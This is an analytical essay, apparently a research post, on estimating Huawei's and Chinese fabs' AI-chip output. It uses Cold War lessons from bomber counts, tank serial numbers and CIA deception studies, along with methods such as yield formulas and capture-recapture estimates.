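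Halperin and Stone's objections do not undermine Wohlstetter's count of launchers, which they largely accepted. They added that the Soviets had kept obsolete missiles in service longer than officials expected, so new construction did not account for all of the error. They also wrote that Americans were slow to believe the Soviets could develop a new weapon, then too quick to assume they could easily mass-produce it, and finally surprised at how long they kept producing it. This pattern fits the Soviet record well.

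### SMIC's 7nm chips

American officials were also slow to believe that SMIC could make 7nm-class chips. When the US government restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, it applied the strictest rules to equipment needed only for chips of 10nm and below. SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which leading chipmakers use to print their finest patterns. In July 2022 TechInsights identified a bitcoin-mining chip as a 7nm chip made by SMIC, and in September 2023 it found a much more complex SMIC 7nm chip, a Kirin processor, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. That month Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, told a congressional committee that the government had no evidence China could make 7nm chips at scale.

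SMIC could make 7nm chips without EUV machines by printing the patterns in several steps. As heise online points out, TSMC's first 7nm generation, which SMIC has reportedly copied, did not need EUV either. An analyst who went by what SMIC's machines were normally used for would have wrongly placed 7nm out of its reach. Because the extra steps cause more defects, it was reasonable to expect low yields and high costs, but not to expect no chips, especially when Huawei had few other places to buy them.

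Raimondo's statement may have been accurate when she made it, since a phone on sale does not show how many its maker can produce. But it predicted the next three years poorly, as Huawei probably used about 8,000 wafers a month to make Kirin chips in that period.

### Plants missing from the count

Most estimates of China's 7nm-class capacity start with SMIC, so they can miss other manufacturers. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing to make such chips in Shanghai. *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* (The Decoder) cites three people familiar with the matter who described Huawei as a partner in the work. According to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, research began in 2025 at a plant called Fab 6. SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker, supported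 the work.

Huali planned to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with SMIC's 20,000 to 50,000. AI chips need few wafers, so even a line that small could produce many of them. At 3,000 wafers a month and half the yield assumed earlier for a die the size of the Ascend 950's, Huali would make enough good dies for about 740,000 two-die chips a year, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total output in 2026. Reaching that total would take a full year of production and a supply of memory. Biren, a Chinese chip designer, reportedly plans to use Huali's line.

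Huawei's own plants are harder to count. heise online cites reports that Huawei runs some itself and others with SMIC, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) mentions several chipmakers linked to Huawei. Neither gives any plant's output. Unclear ownership can also make an estimate too high. If one analyst includes a jointly run plant in SMIC's capacity and another includes it in Huawei's, adding their figures together counts it twice.

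There is therefore good evidence that manufacturers other than SMIC are working on 7nm-class chips, but not that they have made many. In 1964 Air Force intelligence faced a similar problem and added 10% to its count of Soviet launchers to allow for any it had not located. A 10% allowance on 20,000 wafers a month would be 2,000, a little less than Huali's plan. But a fixed percentage suits a stable industry better than an expanding one. The forecasts of the 1960s were too low mainly because the Soviets had not yet started building most of the launchers they would have by 1969, rather than because analysts had missed existing ones.

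### More from the same plants

A manufacturer can also make more of a product by converting lines that used to make something else. Huali has done at least some of this, since it developed its 7nm process at an existing plant. heise online raises the possibility that it may also use older lithography machines there, but nobody has reported how many older wafers Huali gave up. SMIC has far more capacity for older processes than for 7nm-class ones, so converting even a small part of it would matter, though SMIC would not gain one advanced wafer for each older one it gave up. If the new process needed twice as much time on the scarcest machine, a line that had processed 10,000 older wafers a month could process only 5,000 new ones.

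Outsiders could hardly detect faster learning, because output would rise without any new building or machine. For Chinese AI chips, it is still only a hypothesis, because analysts have published single yields and forecasts but no series of measured yields that would show how fast SMIC is improving. By the Poisson formula, if SMIC halved the defect density assumed earlier, from 0.138 to 0.069 per square centimetre, the yield of the Ascend 910C's large die would rise from 40% to 63%, giving almost 60% more good dies per wafer. For the 950's smaller die, the increase in good dies would be about 30%.

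Huawei has clearly redesigned its chips, giving the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, but the resulting gain in working chips has so far only been calculated, not measured.

The Soviets also increased their numbers through a design change. In 1964 U.S. intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would reach 700 launchers by 1970 only if they deployed a new, small ICBM at a rapid rate from about 1967. The Soviets then deployed such a missile, the SS-11, in large numbers. The agencies had identified the change that would make their forecast too low, but had not expected the Soviets to deploy so many of the new missiles.

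### Purchases made before the controls

Purchases made before export controls took effect, or in violation of them, are the best documented source of hidden supply. Huawei's 2025 chips relied mainly on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that it had stockpiled before the controls. An analyst who counted only Chinese HBM production in 2025 would have concluded that Huawei could make almost no Ascend chips with HBM. Estimates based on SMIC's wafers also come out too low if they leave out the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in violation of the controls.

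Manufacturing equipment that SMIC bought early may raise output long after the sales stop, because a lithography machine can be used for years, while Huawei can use a stockpiled memory stack only once. How many more wafers SMIC will get from this equipment is still unknown.

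## What evidence can check an estimate based on capacity?

Analysts can check a capacity estimate by counting finished products or looking for traces they leave, such as serial numbers, sales, and purchases of parts. Observers watching the Fili factory in Moscow gave the CIA a count of 143 Bison heavy bombers by the end of 1960, which was probably about 20% too high. But in 1956 and early 1957, US intelligence agencies had forecast 500 in service by the middle of 1960, almost four times the count for that date.

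### Watching the Fili plant

CIA's *The Aircraft Industry of the Sino-Soviet Bloc, 1960* (1961) gives the count by year:

| Year | Bisons |
|---|---|
| Before 1955 | 2 |
| 1955 | 21 |
| 1956 | 25 |
| 1957 | 33 |
| 1958 | 14 |
| 1959 | 26 |
| 1960 | 22 |
| Total | 143 |

The analysts updated the count every quarter. They credited the plant with four Bisons in the first quarter of 1960, nine in the second and three in the third. In the fourth, poor visibility hindered the observers. There was a strong possibility that the plant had finished only five, but six could have been ready by 19 December, so the analysts entered six. Their total was 143, but they thought the true number could be as low as 134 or as high as 149. The CIA has not released the report's appendix on method, so it is unclear how they distinguished new aircraft from ones that observers had already seen.

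Even a rough count was much better than projecting output from US experience. In July 1956 the CIA's production analysts estimated that Fili had built 29 Bisons in the first half of that year. The later count was 25 for the whole year. The 1956 forecasts required about 16 Bisons a month, but the plant averaged fewer than three in its best year.

Observers could also see what else the plant was making, which analysts could not learn from its floor area. From April 1960 they saw a large helicopter, the Hook, on nearly every visit, and on 22 December they saw four. The analysts concluded that Fili might be switching from bombers to helicopters and expected to find out within months.

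The same report contains figures with much weaker support. At a fighter plant in Tbilisi, observers had never seen more than four new delta-wing fighters at once, and late in 1959 one account described the factory area as "completely bare". The analysts still assumed production was continuing and credited the plant with 56 fighters in 1960. A reader who saw only the tables could not tell that the Bison figure came from regular observation and the Tbilisi figure largely from an assumption.

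The analysts also revised their estimates for other bombers. They raised their figure for Badger medium bombers built in 1955 from 300, their July 1956 estimate, to 451. They had underestimated production of the Badger, which the Soviets were building in large numbers, while overestimating production of the bomber that worried Washington.

The analysts counted 52 new Bear turboprop heavy bombers in 1955 and 1956 and none afterwards. That count may have been too low, since about 100 Bears stayed in service throughout the Cold War, according to the CIA history. The Soviets must have built dozens more, either after 1960 or without the analysts noticing. The analysts knew the Bear plant was overhauling and modifying old aircraft, and they could easily have missed a new Bear parked among them.

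### How many Bisons were there?

Later sources disagree about the Bison total. The CIA history says that the Soviets built fewer than 100, while CIA (1965), a set of briefing notes, estimates 150. Two accounts of the aircraft's development break their totals down by version, so it is possible to see where they differ:

| Version | Goebel | Military Review |
|---|---|---|
| M-4, the original | 34 | About 10 |
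| 3M, with a new wing and other changes | 74 | 74 |
| 3MD, the last version | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 119 | 93 |

The figures on the left come from Goebel's *Myasishchev M-4 / 3M "Bison" & M-50 "Bounder"*, and those on the right from *ZM*, an anonymous Military Review article in rough translation. *ZM* does not give the figure of 74, which is what remains after subtracting the other two versions from its total. So the two accounts agree on the main version. The two extra 3MDs are prototypes, and nearly all of the remaining difference is in the number of M-4s.

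Ten M-4s is too few, because observers saw 22 Bisons in the air together on 26 April 1956. According to Goebel, the first 3M had flown only a month earlier, and both 3M prototypes were converted M-4s. The 22 aircraft must therefore have started as M-4s. Using 22 instead of ten raises the lower total from 93 to about 105, and it would be higher if any M-4s stayed on the ground that day. A photo caption at aviadejavu.ru gives 33 production M-4s, close to Goebel's figure. The article's "about 10" may be the first batch, since it reports that the government ordered 11 M-4s for 1954 and 1955.

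The best estimate is about 120 Bisons, and "fewer than 100" is probably wrong. Only the factory's delivery records could show the exact number.

If 119 is right, the CIA had counted 24 Bisons too many by the end of 1960, and the true figure was well outside its range. The range may have been too narrow because the analysts expected their errors to cancel. If each quarter's count were typically off by one aircraft, and as likely to be too high as too low, the total would be off by only about five after 24 quarters (the square root of 24). But errors in the same direction add up, and counting one Bison too many every quarter from 1955 through 1960 would produce the full excess of 24.

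Observers could easily have made such an error by counting a bomber twice when it stood outside the factory during two visits, or when it came back for repairs. They could also have missed some bombers, because the plant's runway was short and, according to the CIA briefing notes, some Bisons left by barge for a test centre outside Moscow. The double counts must have outnumbered the missed aircraft.

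### Serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks.

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures five of them, numbered 14, 37, 58, 83 and 110. The factory has built at least 110 tanks, and the gaps between the captured numbers can be used to estimate how many more it has built. There are 13 missing numbers below 14, then gaps of 22, 20, 24 and 26 between the captured tanks, so the average gap is 21. If the captured tanks are a random sample, the gap above the highest number should on average be as long as the others, so the best estimate is 110 + 21 = 131 tanks.

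The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *m* be the highest number seen and *k* the number of tanks captured. Below *m* there are *m* − *k* missing numbers, divided among *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*) ÷ *k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. Adding that gap to the highest number gives

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

With only five captured tanks, the estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 22 tanks. Even if the factory had built 200, there would be about one chance in 20 that all five were numbered 110 or lower. With 20 captured tanks, the typical error falls to about six. The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the factory, so a few dozen serial numbers can be enough to estimate an output of thousands.

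The formula gives the total built since the numbering began. To get monthly output, analysts also need to know when some of the tanks were made. They can then estimate the total at two dates and subtract.

Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described the wartime work in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) and compared the estimates with German records captured after the war:

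| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

Conventional intelligence estimates were between four and eight times the actual figures. Estimates from serial numbers were 39% too high for June 1940, then 10% and 4% too low.

The analysts later combined markings with capacity. In early 1944 they had road wheels from two Panther tanks. They estimated from the mould markings how many moulds the Germans were using, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. They concluded that Germany had built 270 Panthers in February 1944; the records show 276. The estimate relied on the capacity of wheel moulds instead of factory floor space. It worked because the markings came from moulds that were in use making Panther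 wheels, so the analysts did not have to guess utilisation or allocation.

The method fails if the serial numbers are not consecutive. If a factory skips from number 500 to 1,001 when it introduces a new model, it will seem to have built 500 extra tanks, unless the analyst notices that no captured tank has a number in between. The sample can also be unrepresentative. Tanks at the front may be older than those still in training units, which would make the estimate too low.

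A manufacturer or government can also tamper with serial numbers. According to a caption at aviadejavu.ru, a censor altered the construction number in a photograph of one Bison bomber.

Analysts could in principle apply the formula to Ascend chips, or the cards that carry them, if Huawei numbers them in sequence. Huawei could easily prevent this by giving each product a random code and keeping the real sequence in its own database.

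### Traces of AI chips

Other evidence about finished chips measures something different from output, and some of it arrives long after the chips do:

| Evidence | What it measures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings and dies | Who made the parts, and when the chip was packaged | Months after sale, once a laboratory has opened the chip | The chips opened may not be typical |
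| Revenue | Money received from customers | Quarterly or yearly, with some leaks earlier | Prices change, and sales may include whole systems |
| Cloud companies' purchases | Customers' spending or orders | Quarterly for listed companies, often never for private ones | Spending includes buildings and foreign chips, and customers can cancel orders |
| Equipment imports | Machines that could add capacity | Monthly or quarterly, often a year or more before any chips | Machines may stand idle or make other products |
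| Memory imports | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) available for new chips | Monthly or quarterly for legal trade | Buyers may stockpile or smuggle it |
| Installed clusters | Chips in use | Months after delivery | Outsiders may not know how many chips a cluster contains |

Opening chips gives the firmest evidence, but only about the few chips opened. Teardowns have found TSMC dies in the Ascend 910C, and one cited by Epoch AI also found memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Estimating how often Huawei used foreign parts requires opening many chips. If a laboratory bought ten 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, up to 26% of all 910Cs could still contain SMIC dies, with 95% confidence. With 30 chips, that limit would fall to about 10%.

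Many chips also carry a date code, usually the year and week of packaging. A large sample could show whether output was rising. But the dies inside may have come from old stock, so date codes are better evidence of Huawei's output than of SMIC's.

An analyst needs a price to convert revenue into a number of chips, and prices are uncertain. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the Ascend 950DT and thinks about $20,000 is a reasonable guess, twice what Reuters' sources had expected. Sales of $2 billion would therefore mean 100,000 chips at the higher price and 200,000 at the lower. Revenue can also arrive in a different year from the chips if customers pay in advance.

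Purchases by cloud companies would be a useful cross-check, because the buyer and the seller keep separate accounts. But only some buyers publish their spending, and they rarely say how much goes on Chinese chips. Orders are less reliable than spending because, when chips are scarce, a customer may order from several suppliers and expect each to deliver only part of its order. An analyst who adds up the order books would count the same demand two or three times.

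Import data cover inputs, so they are better for setting a ceiling on output than for counting it. For example, Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM limits how many Ascend chips it could build with that memory in total, but not how many in any one year, because Huawei could choose when to use it. Smuggled memory does not appear in customs data, but buyers still have to pay for it. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei's expected domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, even at a low price, and calls this implausible. Analysts can therefore rule out the largest hidden flows without direct evidence of smuggling.

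Installed clusters are the nearest equivalent to bombers on an airfield, but they vary widely in size. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor to the CloudMatrix 384, can link up to 8,192 processors, in racks of 64. A thousand "systems" could therefore mean anything from 64,000 chips, if Huawei counts each rack as a system, to 8.2 million, if it counts each full SuperPoD. The higher figure exceeds every estimate of Huawei's output.

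Analysts can estimate how many clusters they have missed if two of them search independently. Suppose one finds 40 clusters in procurement records, another finds 30 in satellite pictures, and 12 are on both lists. The first analyst found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If the first analyst also found 40% of all clusters, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, so 42 were missed. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same large, conspicuous sites and miss small ones.

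### What could a rival fake?

In May 1957, after a scientific panel had asked for a way to discover hoaxes, the US intelligence agencies tested whether the Soviet Union could have faked the evidence behind US estimates. Their special estimate, the CIA's study of Soviet deception, distinguished deception (leading an enemy to a false conclusion) from concealment (only keeping the enemy ignorant).

The agencies first separated out the evidence that nobody could have faked. They then assumed the rest was a hoax and considered whether such a hoax would have been worth it to the Soviets.

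The evidence that the Soviets could not have faked included a sighting of 34 heavy bombers in the air in April 1956. The agencies also considered it proven that the Soviets could build substantially more. They estimated that the Soviets would have about 80 in July 1956, so fewer than half of the bombers were certain. The Soviets had the means to fake the evidence for the rest, but the agencies doubted that they had done so.

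The agencies also considered the opposite trick, in which the Soviets showed some bombers and hid many more. They thought this unlikely because a fair amount of evidence from independent sources gave no sign of extra aircraft. That was a sound argument about the bombers the Soviets already had, but it could not check the forecast for 1960, which included bombers not yet built.

The agencies had very little direct evidence about Soviet missiles, though they considered it virtually immune to faking. They worried more about concealment, including the chance that the Soviets were selectively releasing genuine information. But they based their estimate mainly on American experience, and wrote that it would have been the same in most respects without the direct evidence. A Soviet hoax could therefore hardly have changed the estimate, and accurate information could have changed it only if the agencies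 had much more of it.

Faking evidence can be as hard as building the real thing. The agencies concluded that fabricating the evidence they had of the Soviet radar network would have been at least as hard as building and running a real one. Some of the evidence about AI chips would also be hard to fake, while some would be easy.

A working die is hard to fake. If a laboratory opens an Ascend chip and finds a large die with the features of SMIC's process, SMIC must have made at least that die. Huawei could send its best samples to reviewers, but it has less control over chips that a laboratory buys from an ordinary customer.

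Markings, shipment announcements and leaked production targets are easy to distort. Huawei can print a different date on a package, count small systems as large ones or leak an ambitious plan to a journalist, all without making another chip. It can also mislead without lying, by publishing true figures about its best product and nothing about the others.

The Chinese government can distort or conceal evidence that a company cannot. It could stop publishing detailed customs data, or tell state-owned buyers to keep their purchases secret. It has less influence over the accounts of foreign equipment makers, because those companies must satisfy their own auditors and regulators. Chinese buyers can still hide their orders by placing them through companies in other countries.

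Overhead images can mislead about installed AI clusters, because an empty hall can look like a data centre and a working cluster can sit in an ordinary building. Electricity use is harder to fake, because faking it would mean paying to run machines that do nothing useful. But it cannot show whether the chips are Huawei's or Nvidia's.

The agencies guarded against deception mainly by collecting evidence from many independent sources. For chips, that means checking who first supplied each number. Three news reports that rely on the same Huawei insider count as one source. Agreement among a laboratory's teardown, a memory supplier's accounts and a customer's installed cluster is much stronger evidence, because Huawei would have to mislead three organisations in different ways to fake that agreement.

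### From a ceiling and a floor to a range

A capacity ceiling and an observed floor together give a range, which analysts can narrow as more evidence arrives.

Huawei's production of the Ascend 950DT in 2026 depends on scarce HBM. Epoch AI's assumptions imply about 1.95 million suitable stacks from Chinese makers and smugglers combined. Each chip needs four, so Huawei could make at most about 490,000 chips, and only if it got every stack and no package failed. If outsiders could confirm 100,000 of these chips in known data centres (an invented figure), the true number made would be between 100,000 and 490,000.

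Analysts can narrow that wide range by estimating what share of the chips they have found. If they think they have found 25% to 60%, the 100,000 confirmed chips imply a total of about 170,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 falls within this range. In estimating the share, analysts have to allow for chips that Huawei has finished but customers have not yet installed. Comparing independent searches, as with the lists of clusters, can help them estimate it.

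| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed chips and memory ceiling | 100,000 | 490,000 |
| After allowing for chips not yet found | 170,000 | 400,000 |

It is best to publish both ranges, because a single figure of 320,000 would hide the ways the estimate could be wrong. The wider range is wrong only if someone has miscounted the chips or underestimated the supply of memory. The narrower one is also wrong if analysts have misjudged how much they can see.

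The count can also change what analysts believe about the ceiling. If they search well and still find few chips, the rival is probably using only part of its capacity, as US intelligence agencies concluded about Soviet missiles in 1961.

If a count exceeds the ceiling, either the count is wrong or the ceiling left out a source of supply. The count of Huawei's 2025 shipments was about four times the US Commerce Department's ceiling, a gap too large to blame on counting errors. The ceiling most likely left out the stock of dies from TSMC.
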